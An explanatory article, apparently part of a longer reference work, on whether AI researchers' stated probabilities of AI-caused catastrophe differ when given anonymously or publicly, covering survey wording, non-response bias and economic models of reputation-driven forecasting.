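# Anonymous and public elicitation of AI catastrophe probabilities, and social desirability bias

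## What is being asked, and what it means to answer anonymously

An AI catastrophe probability, usually called "p(doom)" in conversation, is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. AI researchers have given these estimates in surveys since 2016, and some also give them to journalists, legislators and each other. Millions of people first learned of the practice in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social platform X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put his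 own estimate above 10% within the next decade.

In a passage reprinted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate what these people believe. Critics mentioned in the same article suspect that the companies play up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Both accusations assume that what a person says about AI catastrophe depends on who will hear it.

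### The number and its wordings

P(doom) has no standard definition, and there is no standard method for estimating it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that "doom" may mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity (people survive but no longer control their future) or the collapse of civilisation, and that many experts give no time limit. The estimates they list from named people range from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Much of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but some of it probably comes from people estimating different outcomes or time periods.

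Take the figures that circulated in September. Hubinger's was for AI killing all humans within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly"; both figures appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Amodei's phrase could cover a good deal short of extinction, yet Grey and Segerie list him in the same column as Hinton. These events nest inside one another, so for any one consistent person

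P(extinction within ten years) ≤ P(extinction ever) ≤ P(extinction or permanent disempowerment ever) ≤ P(things go really badly).

Someone could answer 3% to the first and 25% to the last without having changed her mind or shaded anything.

Surveys fix the wording of the question, which helps, though less than one might hope. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the median answer in 2022 was 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified humanity losing control of AI as the cause. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe.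 Individual respondents need not have been inconsistent, because AI Impacts randomly assigns them different versions of the question, and a median of round-number answers can easily jump from 5% to 10%. But the result does suggest that wording can affect answers considerably when respondents have no calculation to rely on.

The reported figure also depends on which summary statistic is used. For 2023, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports a median of 5% on three of the four extinction-type questions and 10% on the other. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean, but by Grey and Segerie's account, the mean for the version with a hundred-year limit was 14.4%, pulled up by a minority of very high answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues,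 reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an answer of roughly 10% or more, depending on the question.

In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a change in a question's wording had a far larger effect than any of these, moving respondents' estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000, according to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025). Embarrassment in front of an audience seems unlikely to have so large an effect. A comparison between anonymous and named answers is therefore of little use unless both groups were given the same event, time limit and answer format.

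### Who can link the answer to the person

Suppose a researcher at an AI company privately puts the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 20%. She could share that estimate in several ways.

If she answers anonymously, nobody can link the number to her, including the people running the survey. AI Impacts writes to each author individually, sends reminders and pays respondents, and anyone running a survey that way has to know at some point who has taken part, even if they store the names apart from the answers. In a confidential survey, the researchers could connect her to her 20% but promise not to reveal the connection. She has to believe that promise, and also that her job title, country and years in the field will not let a reader of the published data work out who she is (re-identification).

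She might instead join a panel of a dozen experts who see each other's names beside the estimates. The public doesn't see her answer, but these may be the dozen people whose opinion of her work she cares about most, and any of them can ask her to explain herself. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone "accountability". If a newspaper prints "20%" next to her name, the answer is attributed. Her employer, her colleagues and strangers can all read it, and she can't choose who does. Finally, she can say it aloud to listeners she has picked, or whose views she knows, such as a senator's staff, a funder or her own team over lunch. She can then adjust the message to suit them, which is called audience tuning.

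These settings differ both in whether anyone can link the answer to the respondent and in who hears it, so they don't form a single ranking from least to most exposed. Coxon's remark concerns only who hears the answer. The senior people he described were not anonymous when they voiced fear in private, because he knew who they were. He was comparing what they tell a trusted colleague with what they tell a reporter. He was also talking about phrasing. An executive might tell the reporter about "serious risks" and tell the colleague that he is frightened, yet give both the same 10% if they asked for a number.

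### Approval, and from whom

Social desirability bias occurs when respondents shift their answers towards what they think their audience will approve of. The textbook cases are questions about drinking and voting. Nearly everyone agrees on the respectable answers to these, so a researcher can guess in advance that people will understate how much they drink and overstate how often they vote. There is no such agreement about AI catastrophe, which makes the direction of the bias harder to predict.

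A newcomer at an AI safety institute who says 0.1% may look as if she hasn't read the research, while in a university machine-learning department she might hesitate to say 20%. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the September statements "deranged" and wrote that he, like many computer scientists without formal connections to Silicon Valley, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. A doctoral student whose adviser agrees with Newport has a reason to keep a high estimate to herself.

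It is harder to tell what answer a company's press office would prefer. Axios reported that, weeks before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing, commentators took Hubinger's post for either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists the motives that cynics attribute to the companies: making the product sound powerful, drawing attention away from present harms, and persuading governments to trust only a few large firms. He argues that these explanations are all false, partly because the people now issuing warnings were doing so before they had companies. But an employee can feel watched without knowing which explanation is true, because she only has to guess whether her employer would like a high number, a low number or silence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, began his remarks by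 saying that he was posting in a personal capacity.

Respondents can also misjudge what their colleagues would approve of. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, according to Alexander's summary, more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A researcher who keeps her 20% estimate to herself because she expects colleagues to find it cranky may be wrong about them. Her answer still shifts, because the bias depends on the approval she expects.

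Approval also changes over time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says talk of extinction was for years mostly outside "career-safe" political speech, until senators of both parties took it up in September 2026. If public figures state higher numbers in 2026 than they did in 2023, they may have become more worried, or they may have found that high numbers now draw less disapproval. Researchers therefore have to establish the direction of the bias for each audience, and possibly for each year.

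Shading an answer is different from deceiving oneself. A researcher who believes the risk is 20% but tells a journalist 5% is shading, because she knowingly reports a more convenient number. Now suppose that her salary, her friends and her sense of doing good all depend on the risk being small, and that over some years she comes to believe 5%. She will then say 5% even on an anonymous web form. Anonymity can remove shading but not self-deception. So if anonymous and named answers match, that is evidence against shading, but social pressure could still have shaped the belief itself. Social pressure could also raise estimates. Someone whose friends all work on preventing catastrophe may just as sincerely come to believe the risk is higher.

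Some respondents may have no existing estimate to misreport. In the 2023 survey, people who had discussed smarter-than-human machines a few times at most gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Many of them probably made up the figure on the spot. If so, any hint about what the questioner wants could affect their answers even if they aren't hiding anything.

Speakers can also adjust what they say to an audience without distorting their views. Axios points out that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas most people hear it like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. A speaker who leaves out the number when addressing a general audience may be trying to avoid being misunderstood.

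### A question that nobody will score

Forecasters shade their answers less when they expect others to find out. Grey and Segerie describe a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021, in which forecasters predicted the best AI model's score a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, and everyone could see the size of the error.

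A scoring rule turns this kind of exposure into an incentive. Under the Brier score, a common one, a forecaster who reports probability r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. If she actually believes the probability is p, her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Her report does not affect the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when she reports exactly what she believes. If our researcher believes 20% and reports 5%, she would expect an extra penalty of 0.0225. That is small, but over many questions such penalties add up to a visibly worse record, which gives her a reason to report what she believes that she can weigh against the approval she might win by shading her answer.

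For AI catastrophe this counterweight is missing. A question with no time limit can never resolve to "no", and most people who answer a question that runs to 2100 will die before it resolves. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Even Hubinger's estimate, which has a usable deadline, is almost impossible to refute, because any probability not far above 10% still makes survival the more likely outcome.

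Scoring the answers anyway would make matters worse. Suppose a tournament promises to score everyone in 2036, and consider only extinction. The only people who ever collect a score are people in a world where it did not happen, so the penalty that anyone actually pays is r². This is smallest at r = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. In that world the honest 20% costs 0.04 and the shaded 5% costs 0.0025. A respondent who cares about her score would be pushed towards zero. (Disempowerment that leaves survivors is a partial exception, though it would be odd to count on a functioning scoreboard.)

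The only things left to keep a respondent's answer true to her belief are her honesty and whatever her reputation gains from seeming thoughtful. For many people, honesty may well be enough. But when a false report carries almost no penalty, a small reward for pleasing the audience can change the answer, and nobody can later check whether it did.

### The same person, or different people

A reporting effect is the difference between what one person would say under two conditions, such as anonymous and attributed. A selection effect is a difference between two sets of answers that arises because different people gave them. If twenty famous people in a magazine give an average estimate of 30% and a survey of thousands has a median of 5%, the famous people may be exaggerating, the survey respondents may be holding back, or people with high estimates may be the ones who agree to interviews. Surveys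 also have a selection effect, called non-response bias, when the people who don't answer would have answered differently from those who do. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey.

Nolan's article notes that the 10% from the 2022 survey is close to Hubinger's figure, but the two differ in more than whether names were attached. Hubinger gave his estimate in 2026, under his own name and as an employee of an AI company, for the death of all humans within a decade. The survey respondents were published machine-learning researchers who answered four years earlier, without their names attached, about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. Any of these differences could have moved the two numbers closer together or further apart, so their closeness is no evidence that people say the same thing in public as in private.

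Following one person over time removes selection effects, but that person's beliefs may also change. Lichtenberg writes that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about risk. Hinton had also just revised his view of how soon general AI might arrive, so a change in what he said could come from the new freedom or from the new belief.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of anonymity is to ask one group of people the same question and randomly assign each person to answer anonymously or by name. The two halves should then have similar beliefs, apart from chance differences, so any larger gap between their average answers is a reporting effect. This works only if people stay in the half they were assigned to. If the most worried researchers withdraw when they learn that their names will appear, the named half will look less worried even if nobody in it understated their estimate.

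## Theory: why a stated probability may depend on who hears it

A small model is enough to show how one belief can produce several public numbers. A respondent would like to report what she believes, and she would also like her audience to approve. Let p be the probability she believes, a the probability her audience would most like to hear, and r the probability she reports. Suppose she chooses r to minimise

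(r − p)² + λ(r − a)².

Here (r − p)² is her discomfort at misreporting, (r − a)² is the disapproval she expects, and λ is how much she minds disapproval compared with misreporting. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = (p + λa)/(1 + λ),

a weighted average of what she believes and what the audience wants. Take a researcher who believes 30% and minds the two equally, so that λ = 1. She tells an audience that favours 5% that the risk is 17.5%, and she tells an audience that favours 60% that it is 45%. If no audience can link the answer to her, λ should fall to roughly zero and she reports 30%.

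The model also implies that comparing averages can miss shading. Suppose three colleagues believe 1%, 5% and 9%, and all speak to the audience that favours 5%. With λ = 1 they report 3%, 5% and 7%. Two of the three have shaded their answers and the spread has halved, but the average is still 5%.

A scoring rule with real stakes would reduce the effective λ. If the researcher also expects to face k times the Brier penalty, the weight on (r − p)² rises from 1 to 1 + k, which has the same effect as cutting λ to λ/(1 + k). With k = 9, her answer to the audience that favours 5% rises from 17.5% to 27.7%. But for AI catastrophe, she has little reason to expect that anyone will enforce the penalty, so k is close to zero and the effective λ barely changes.

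In this model the report always lies between the belief and the approved answer. It doesn't explain why an audience would approve of one number over another, or why someone might overshoot the approved answer. Economists have studied both questions in forecasters and advisers who care about their reputations.

### Wanting to look well informed

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, asked why managers copy each other's investments while ignoring substantial information of their own. In their model, as Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) explain it, some managers are able and some are not, and neither they nor their employers know which. Able managers all see the same informative evidence, while the others see noise. Suppose Ruth decides first, and Omar's evidence contradicts her decision. If he follows his evidence and is wrong, he looks incompetent. If he copies Ruth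 and both are wrong, their employers can attribute the mistake to bad luck, because two able managers would have seen the same misleading evidence. Omar therefore copies Ruth, and so does everyone who decides after him.

Now suppose Ruth has told a newspaper that the chance of AI catastrophe is 5%, and a reporter then asks Omar for his estimate. The model predicts that named answers will cluster around whichever number was made public first, whether that is 5% or 40%. Anonymous answers should cluster less, because nobody can judge Omar for an answer that isn't linked to his name.

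Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the 1990 paper, showed that herding does not generally require shared errors, so the argument can apply even to researchers at different institutions, who may not share theirs. Suppose everyone initially thinks an investment will probably pay off, and Ruth invests after seeing favorable evidence. Omar's contrary evidence cancels hers, so he still thinks the investment will probably pay off. He invests too, because backing the likelier outcome makes him look able.

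The same two economists later dropped the sequence and looked at a forecaster on her own. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), *The strategy of professional forecasting*, the forecaster combines public information, which has precision ν and points to μ, with private evidence, which has precision τ and points to s. Her honest forecast is

h = (τs + νμ)/(τ + ν).

Suppose the public expects economic growth of 2%, a forecaster's own evidence points to 6%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 4%. If the market takes that forecast as honest, it can infer that her evidence pointed to 6%. But she expects growth of 4%, so she expects that evidence to look two percentage points off when the real figure arrives. She would look better informed if the market thought her evidence had pointed to 4%. To create that impression she has to forecast 3%, so her wish to look accurate moves her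 away from her most accurate forecast.

People who understand this will stop taking the forecaster's number at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in equilibrium the forecasts are no longer shaded, but they are less precise. The forecaster can credibly convey whether her evidence lies above or below the consensus, but not how far. Applied to AI catastrophe, this result predicts that answers given under a person's name will amount to "higher than most people think" or "lower than most people think". People might express these answers in a few stock figures such as 5% and 10%, but ordinary rounding would produce much the same pattern.

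The pull towards the consensus described so far depends on the forecaster not knowing how good she is. If she does know, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, she has a reason to exaggerate, because an extreme forecast suggests precise information. They also describe a model by Prendergast and Stole in which the evaluator sees only a manager's action, never the outcome, and managers again put too much weight on their private evidence. An AI researcher asked about extinction is in a similar position, since nobody can check her answer. She may do best to agree with respected colleagues if she is unsure of her ability, and to disagree with them loudly if she is sure of it.

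Competition also leads forecasters to exaggerate. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a winner-take-all contest, a forecaster gains most by being right when few others are, so she moves further from the consensus than her evidence warrants. She limits the exaggeration because her honest forecast is still the most likely to be correct. A journalist looking for a quotable number gives attention immediately, regardless of accuracy. This removes the reason for restraint, so attention-seeking should push named answers towards both ends of the scale.

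Anonymous answers may be an unreliable benchmark for honesty. Marinovic and colleagues warn that their theory makes no prediction about anonymous answers, because a forecaster with nothing to gain from any particular answer has no strict reason to choose the honest one. People in the industry told them that forecasters often send anonymous surveys the forecast they have already prepared for publication. Changing it takes effort, and an editor who can see both might notice the difference. A researcher who has told reporters "10%" for three years may well type 10% into an anonymous form out of habit, so a match between the two numbers would be weak evidence that the public one was sincere.

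### Wanting to look unbiased

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser who wants the same things as her listener, so she has no immediate reason to lie to him. But he suspects that she may be biased, and she wants him to keep listening to her in the future. Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. She may recommend the policy anyway, because opposing it would make her look racist.

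Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous AI system is on the way. He consults an adviser whose evidence is right 80% of the time, but he thinks she is equally likely to be unbiased or an alarmist who would warn of danger whatever the evidence. Suppose also that an unbiased adviser reports honestly. If she warns him, his probability of danger rises to only 60%, whereas a warning from an adviser he fully trusted would have raised it to 80%. His confidence that she is unbiased falls from 50% to 33%. Even if the danger turns out to be real, that confidence recovers only to 44%, because an alarmist would have given the same warning. If she reassures him instead, he becomes certain that she is unbiased.

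An honest adviser who expects to be consulted again can therefore have a reason to reassure the listener even when her evidence is worrying. In Morris's model, if she cares enough about her future influence, the listener learns nothing from either an honest adviser or a biased one. This happens even though the honest adviser wants a good reputation only so that her later advice will do some good.

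Whether a speaker raises or lowers her stated probability depends on which bias the listener suspects. Someone who fears being taken for a "doomer" will lower her number. An AI company's employee has a reason to raise hers if the listener suspects the company of playing down the danger, and to lower it if the listener suspects the company of exaggerating it as marketing. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) identifies circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position to help their reputation. A researcher might give a number that embarrasses her employer partly to show that she is independent.

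Anonymity removes the honest adviser's reason to hold back. But Morris also finds that concern for reputation makes biased advisers give less biased advice, and anonymity removes that restraint too. An anonymous survey may collect franker answers from people who would hold back in public and more exaggerated ones from people who want to influence policy, so its average could be higher or lower than a public survey's.

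### Reasons to expect public numbers to be too low

In April 2021, Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. The report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, replied that 5% seemed far too optimistic. He also complained more broadly that writers in this community had a record of "low-balling" AI risk in public.

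One of Bensinger's examples was a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which gave the chance of transformative AI within twenty years as "at least 10%", with no upper bound. Bensinger accepted that a lower bound is easier to defend and may be all the argument needs. But he worried that readers would remember the lowest number in the author's range as the author's estimate, which can happen even when the author says nothing false.

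After surveying researchers on the risk of AI catastrophe (median answers of 20% and 30% to two versions of the question), Bensinger gave several reasons on the forum why pessimists might keep quiet or soften their figures. Someone who calls a strange new risk likely sounds like a crackpot, while calling it unlikely but worth attention makes them sound like a sober scientist. A high number might also cause a panic, which could speed up a race to build AI or lead to bad regulation. Even pessimists who doubt this may fear being accused of causing a panic. Because intellectuals tend to assume that the status quo will continue, people with unusual views have to spend time explaining and defending them, and may stay silent to avoid the work.

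Bensinger compared this with early 2020, when, in his view, experts played down their worries about COVID-19. Even if each decision to soften a statement was reasonable, the public could still end up with a badly skewed picture. Another participant described unintentionally giving uncharacteristically low probabilities of transformative AI arriving soon in two conversations with people who seemed likely to find high numbers off-putting, and noticing this afterwards. Two remembered conversations are thin evidence, but they suggest that people can shade their probabilities without deliberate calculation.

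Some of Bensinger's reasons concern who chooses to speak publicly. If the first people to publish estimates were optimists, other optimists may have felt encouraged to join them while pessimists held back. He also suspected that people who are hopeful about AI tend to be hopeful about public debate, and so take part in it more. These selection effects would make public estimates too low even if everyone who spoke were candid.

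### Reasons to expect them to be too high

Carlsmith replied that there are also risks of "high-balling". When a mistake could be fatal, a cautious writer may think it responsible to stress the top of her range, and Carlsmith's own range ran from 0.1% to 40%. He wanted to separate what to prepare for from what is most likely. A speaker who confuses the two can give an inflated number without feeling dishonest, just as Karnofsky's lower bound was deflated without being false.

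People can also have a financial reason to give higher estimates. An organisation that works to prevent AI catastrophe will find it hard to raise funds if its staff put the risk at one in a million, and one participant in the 2021 discussion admitted that higher estimates made their own work seem more important. This incentive probably weakens at very high estimates, since a donor who hears 99% may decide that money can't help. If AI companies use fear as marketing, a similar limit applies, because a company would gain little from an estimate so high that a government shut it down.

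Loyalty to a worried community can affect a stated probability even when no money is at stake. Morris quotes the economist Glenn Loury's argument that the people most faithful to a community's values are mostly those who most want to stay in good standing. When someone says something that members lose standing for saying, listeners therefore infer that she doesn't share those values. In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury writes that an unguarded speaker "risks not only being refuted but being classified". He was explaining conformity in general, but the argument also applies to a group in which a low estimate sounds complacent. At an organisation founded to prevent extinction, listeners may quickly infer that someone who gives an estimate of 0.5% doesn't share its values.

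Surveys can exert the same pressure. Bensinger acknowledged that his respondents might have given higher estimates because they knew he thought the risk was high. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to a survey of about 20,000 researchers. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the survey's questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If respondents can infer the organisers' beliefs from the wording, some may adjust their answers to match. Dietterich's refusal also shows how sceptics can drop out, which would raise the result even if everyone who took part answered truthfully.

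None of these arguments comes with an estimate of how large the effect is. Bensinger's arguments are probably somewhat weaker than they were in 2021, as talk of extinction has become more respectable, and the rewards of attention have presumably grown.

### What would tell the accounts apart

The explanations overlap, but they predict different things when researchers compare named with anonymous answers from similar people.

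| Motive | Named answers, compared with anonymous ones | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|
| Winning approval | Closer to what the audience favours | The shift reverses when the audience's preference does |
| Copying earlier speakers | Bunched around numbers already public | The bunching weakens when respondents can't see those numbers |
| Looking well informed, when unsure of one's ability | Closer to the consensus, or vaguer | Named answers vary less |
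| Standing out | Further from the consensus | Named answers vary more, in both directions |
| Avoiding suspicion of bias | Further from what a biased person would say | The shift follows the suspected bias, whatever the audience believes |
| Influencing the published result | Similar, or less extreme | Extreme answers persist under anonymity |

The desire for approval and the desire to seem unbiased are the hardest motives to tell apart, because audiences that favour low probabilities often also suspect speakers of alarmism. An audience that is worried about AI catastrophe but suspects the respondent of exaggerating would help separate them. A respondent who wants approval should then raise her number, and one who wants to seem unbiased should lower it. Experimenters could create this situation by telling respondents separately what the audience believes and what it suspects about them.

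The reputational models also differ on how boldness changes over a career. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that younger forecasters should stay near the consensus because they know little about their own ability, while established forecasters are surer of theirs and exaggerate. Prendergast and Stole's model predicts that managers who make repeated decisions about an unchanging situation will instead start out bold and become reluctant to change their decisions. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's laboratory test of the theory, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found that reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty. An interviewer's visible cynicism might therefore make answers less honest.

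A respondent's wish to influence the published result should depend on how many people answer and how the organisers combine the answers. In a panel of twelve, someone who believes 20% and reports 100% raises the average by nearly seven percentage points. In a survey of a thousand, the same exaggeration raises the average by less than a tenth of a point and may not move the median at all. If extreme anonymous answers are much more common in small panels that report an average than in large surveys of similar people, some respondents are probably trying to move the result.

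## Anonymous and confidential surveys of AI researchers

Most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe from unnamed respondents come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and people quote its 2023 round most often. That autumn, AI Impacts wrote to every author from six leading AI venues whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. About 15% (2,778 people) took part. Participation was confidential rather than anonymous because AI Impacts sent reminders and payments.

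### What the 2023 respondents answered

The survey raised extinction at two points. One question told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page on a prediction-market site, reproduces the question's wording.

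At the end of the survey, each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. About half were asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A quarter got a version with a hundred-year limit. The rest got the version about humans losing control of AI, the only one with a median of 10%.

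AI Impacts reports that at least 95% of the people who answered anything answered each of these kinds of question. It calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question was among the least worried, the true medians would be no lower than the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5%.

### The people who did not answer

The 85% who never took part leave a much bigger gap. Suppose 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They make up only 6% of everyone AI Impacts contacted, so the share in the whole group could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Neither extreme is realistic, but the size of the bias depends on how strongly worry about AI affected the decision to take part.

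Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put a number on this in January 2024, in a comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Suppose worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones. If q is the share of all invited researchers who would say 10% or more, the share among respondents is

3q / (3q + 1 − q).

This comes to 40% if q is about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. He agreed that halving the result would be a significant revision, but thought a threefold difference was implausibly large, given that the organisers had described the survey as being about progress in AI.

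The median is more sensitive to nonresponse than Christiano's example suggests. If 55% of respondents said 5% or more, the same threefold difference in response rates would imply that only 29% of those invited would say so, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

AI Impacts took several steps to keep the difference small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks. AI Impacts also spent roughly $100,000 on $50 payments, which gave people with no interest in extinction a reason to take part. Invitees could still leave after seeing the questions, and about 15% of those who looked at them left without answering any. But they could see at most three pages, and extinction comes up only on the third.

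For 2023, AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for a large number of non-respondents. Women responded at about 66% of the base rate, and those who did generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Since women were only about a tenth of the people invited, this can't have changed the result much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate and gave higher extinction medians, so their lower response rate probably made the published figure slightly too low. But a demographic comparison can't detect differences in opinion about extinction between respondents and non-respondents of the same age, country and employer.

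Respondents' stated interest in the subject provides a better check. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to publicise the risk.

Sceptics who refuse on principle to take part, as Dietterich did, are a separate problem. AI Impacts knows of a few. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up something like 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high. Even if it were, the median would probably stay at 5%. Since 85% of those invited did not respond, these sceptics would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part, the median for the whole group would be at about the 45th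 percentile of the answers received, which is also 5%.

None of this shows that respondents believe the 5% figure. On the question about overall effects, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the median for extinction was at least 5% whether respondents were educated in the United States, Europe or Asia, and whether they worked in industry or academia. A figure this stable could reflect a settled opinion, or it could be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts discusses the worry that respondents unused to probabilities say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. Answering 5% also makes a respondent look neither alarmist nor complacent, and people may keep giving that answer out of habit even when nobody can trace it to them.

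### Whether the questions lead the respondent

Dietterich objected to the questions themselves. Scientific American also quoted the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who did take part and later regretted it. The critics say that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it.

The question about overall effects assumes that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which many researchers dispute. A respondent might give such machines a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 30% chance of an extremely bad result if they did. Her correct answer is then 30%, although she puts the chance of this actually happening at only 3%. Reading her answer as a plain forecast would overstate her estimate tenfold. The assumption seems to have mattered little for the typical respondent, though. The direct question about "future AI advances" doesn't include it,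 and the median answer was also 5%.

Mentioning extinction at all may make it seem more likely, or hint that the organisers take it seriously. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction appeared even as an example. It is therefore unfair to describe the whole survey as a prompt about doom. Testing whether the order affected answers would require comparing the two halves' later extinction estimates. AI Impacts also defends asking the question, because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that.

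Respondents may also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking, which survey researchers call a sponsor effect. AI Impacts has connections to the AI safety community, and some invitees recognise its name or staff. In its defence, it points out that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates. This is decent evidence about who takes part, but much weaker evidence about how they answer. If every respondent who recognised the organisers added five percentage points to please them, the response rates would be the same. Comparing the answers given under each logo would be more informative.

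Some critics suspect the survey's funders. AI Impacts replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of what it raised for the survey was paid to respondents to reduce bias. This reply addresses the organisers' honesty but doesn't show whether respondents were candid.

There is firmer evidence on the effects of wording, because AI Impacts randomised it. For questions about timing, half of the respondents had to give the probability that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years. The other half had to name the year by which it would have a fixed probability. When Grace and colleagues compared the answers about high-level machine intelligence, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away for people given fixed years and 17 years away for people given fixed probabilities. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the aggregate date from 2047 to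 2116, even though a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. (The two sets of questions also differed in their instructions and in what came before them.)

If a change of format can double an answer about timing, the effect of modest social pressure would be hard to detect by comparing surveys. These results also fit the suspicion that many respondents work out their figures while answering.

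Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". But individual forecasts varied enormously, so many respondents must have been wrong about what their colleagues think, or have counted large disagreements as small. Similar mistakes about colleagues' views on extinction would affect social desirability bias, because people who shade their answers move towards the opinion they think others hold.

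The choice of respondents can matter more than all of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a lightly adapted version of ESPAI's direct question before the event began. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper's likely reasons for the tenfold difference from ESPAI's result include the self-selected audience, the small change of wording, the use of ranges instead of a blank box, and more than two years of AI progress. Self-selection seems the most plausible explanation for most of the difference, since people who attend an evening event about AI and extinction don't represent any wider group.

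### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in March 2026, when the Manifold page's author extended its deadline to wait for them. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

More than half of these respondents gave at least 10%, according to Alexander's summary. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. The 51.4% must come from the question about losing control of AI, the only one with a median as high as 10%. If the 2024 figure comes from that same question, opinion may hardly have changed, but if it comes from the question without a stated cause, the median has at least doubled from 5%.

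The respondents answered about two years before the resignations and warnings of September 2026, so their answers can't show whether researchers became more willing to give high probabilities of catastrophe once senators and newspapers were discussing extinction.

### Surveys of people who work on AI safety

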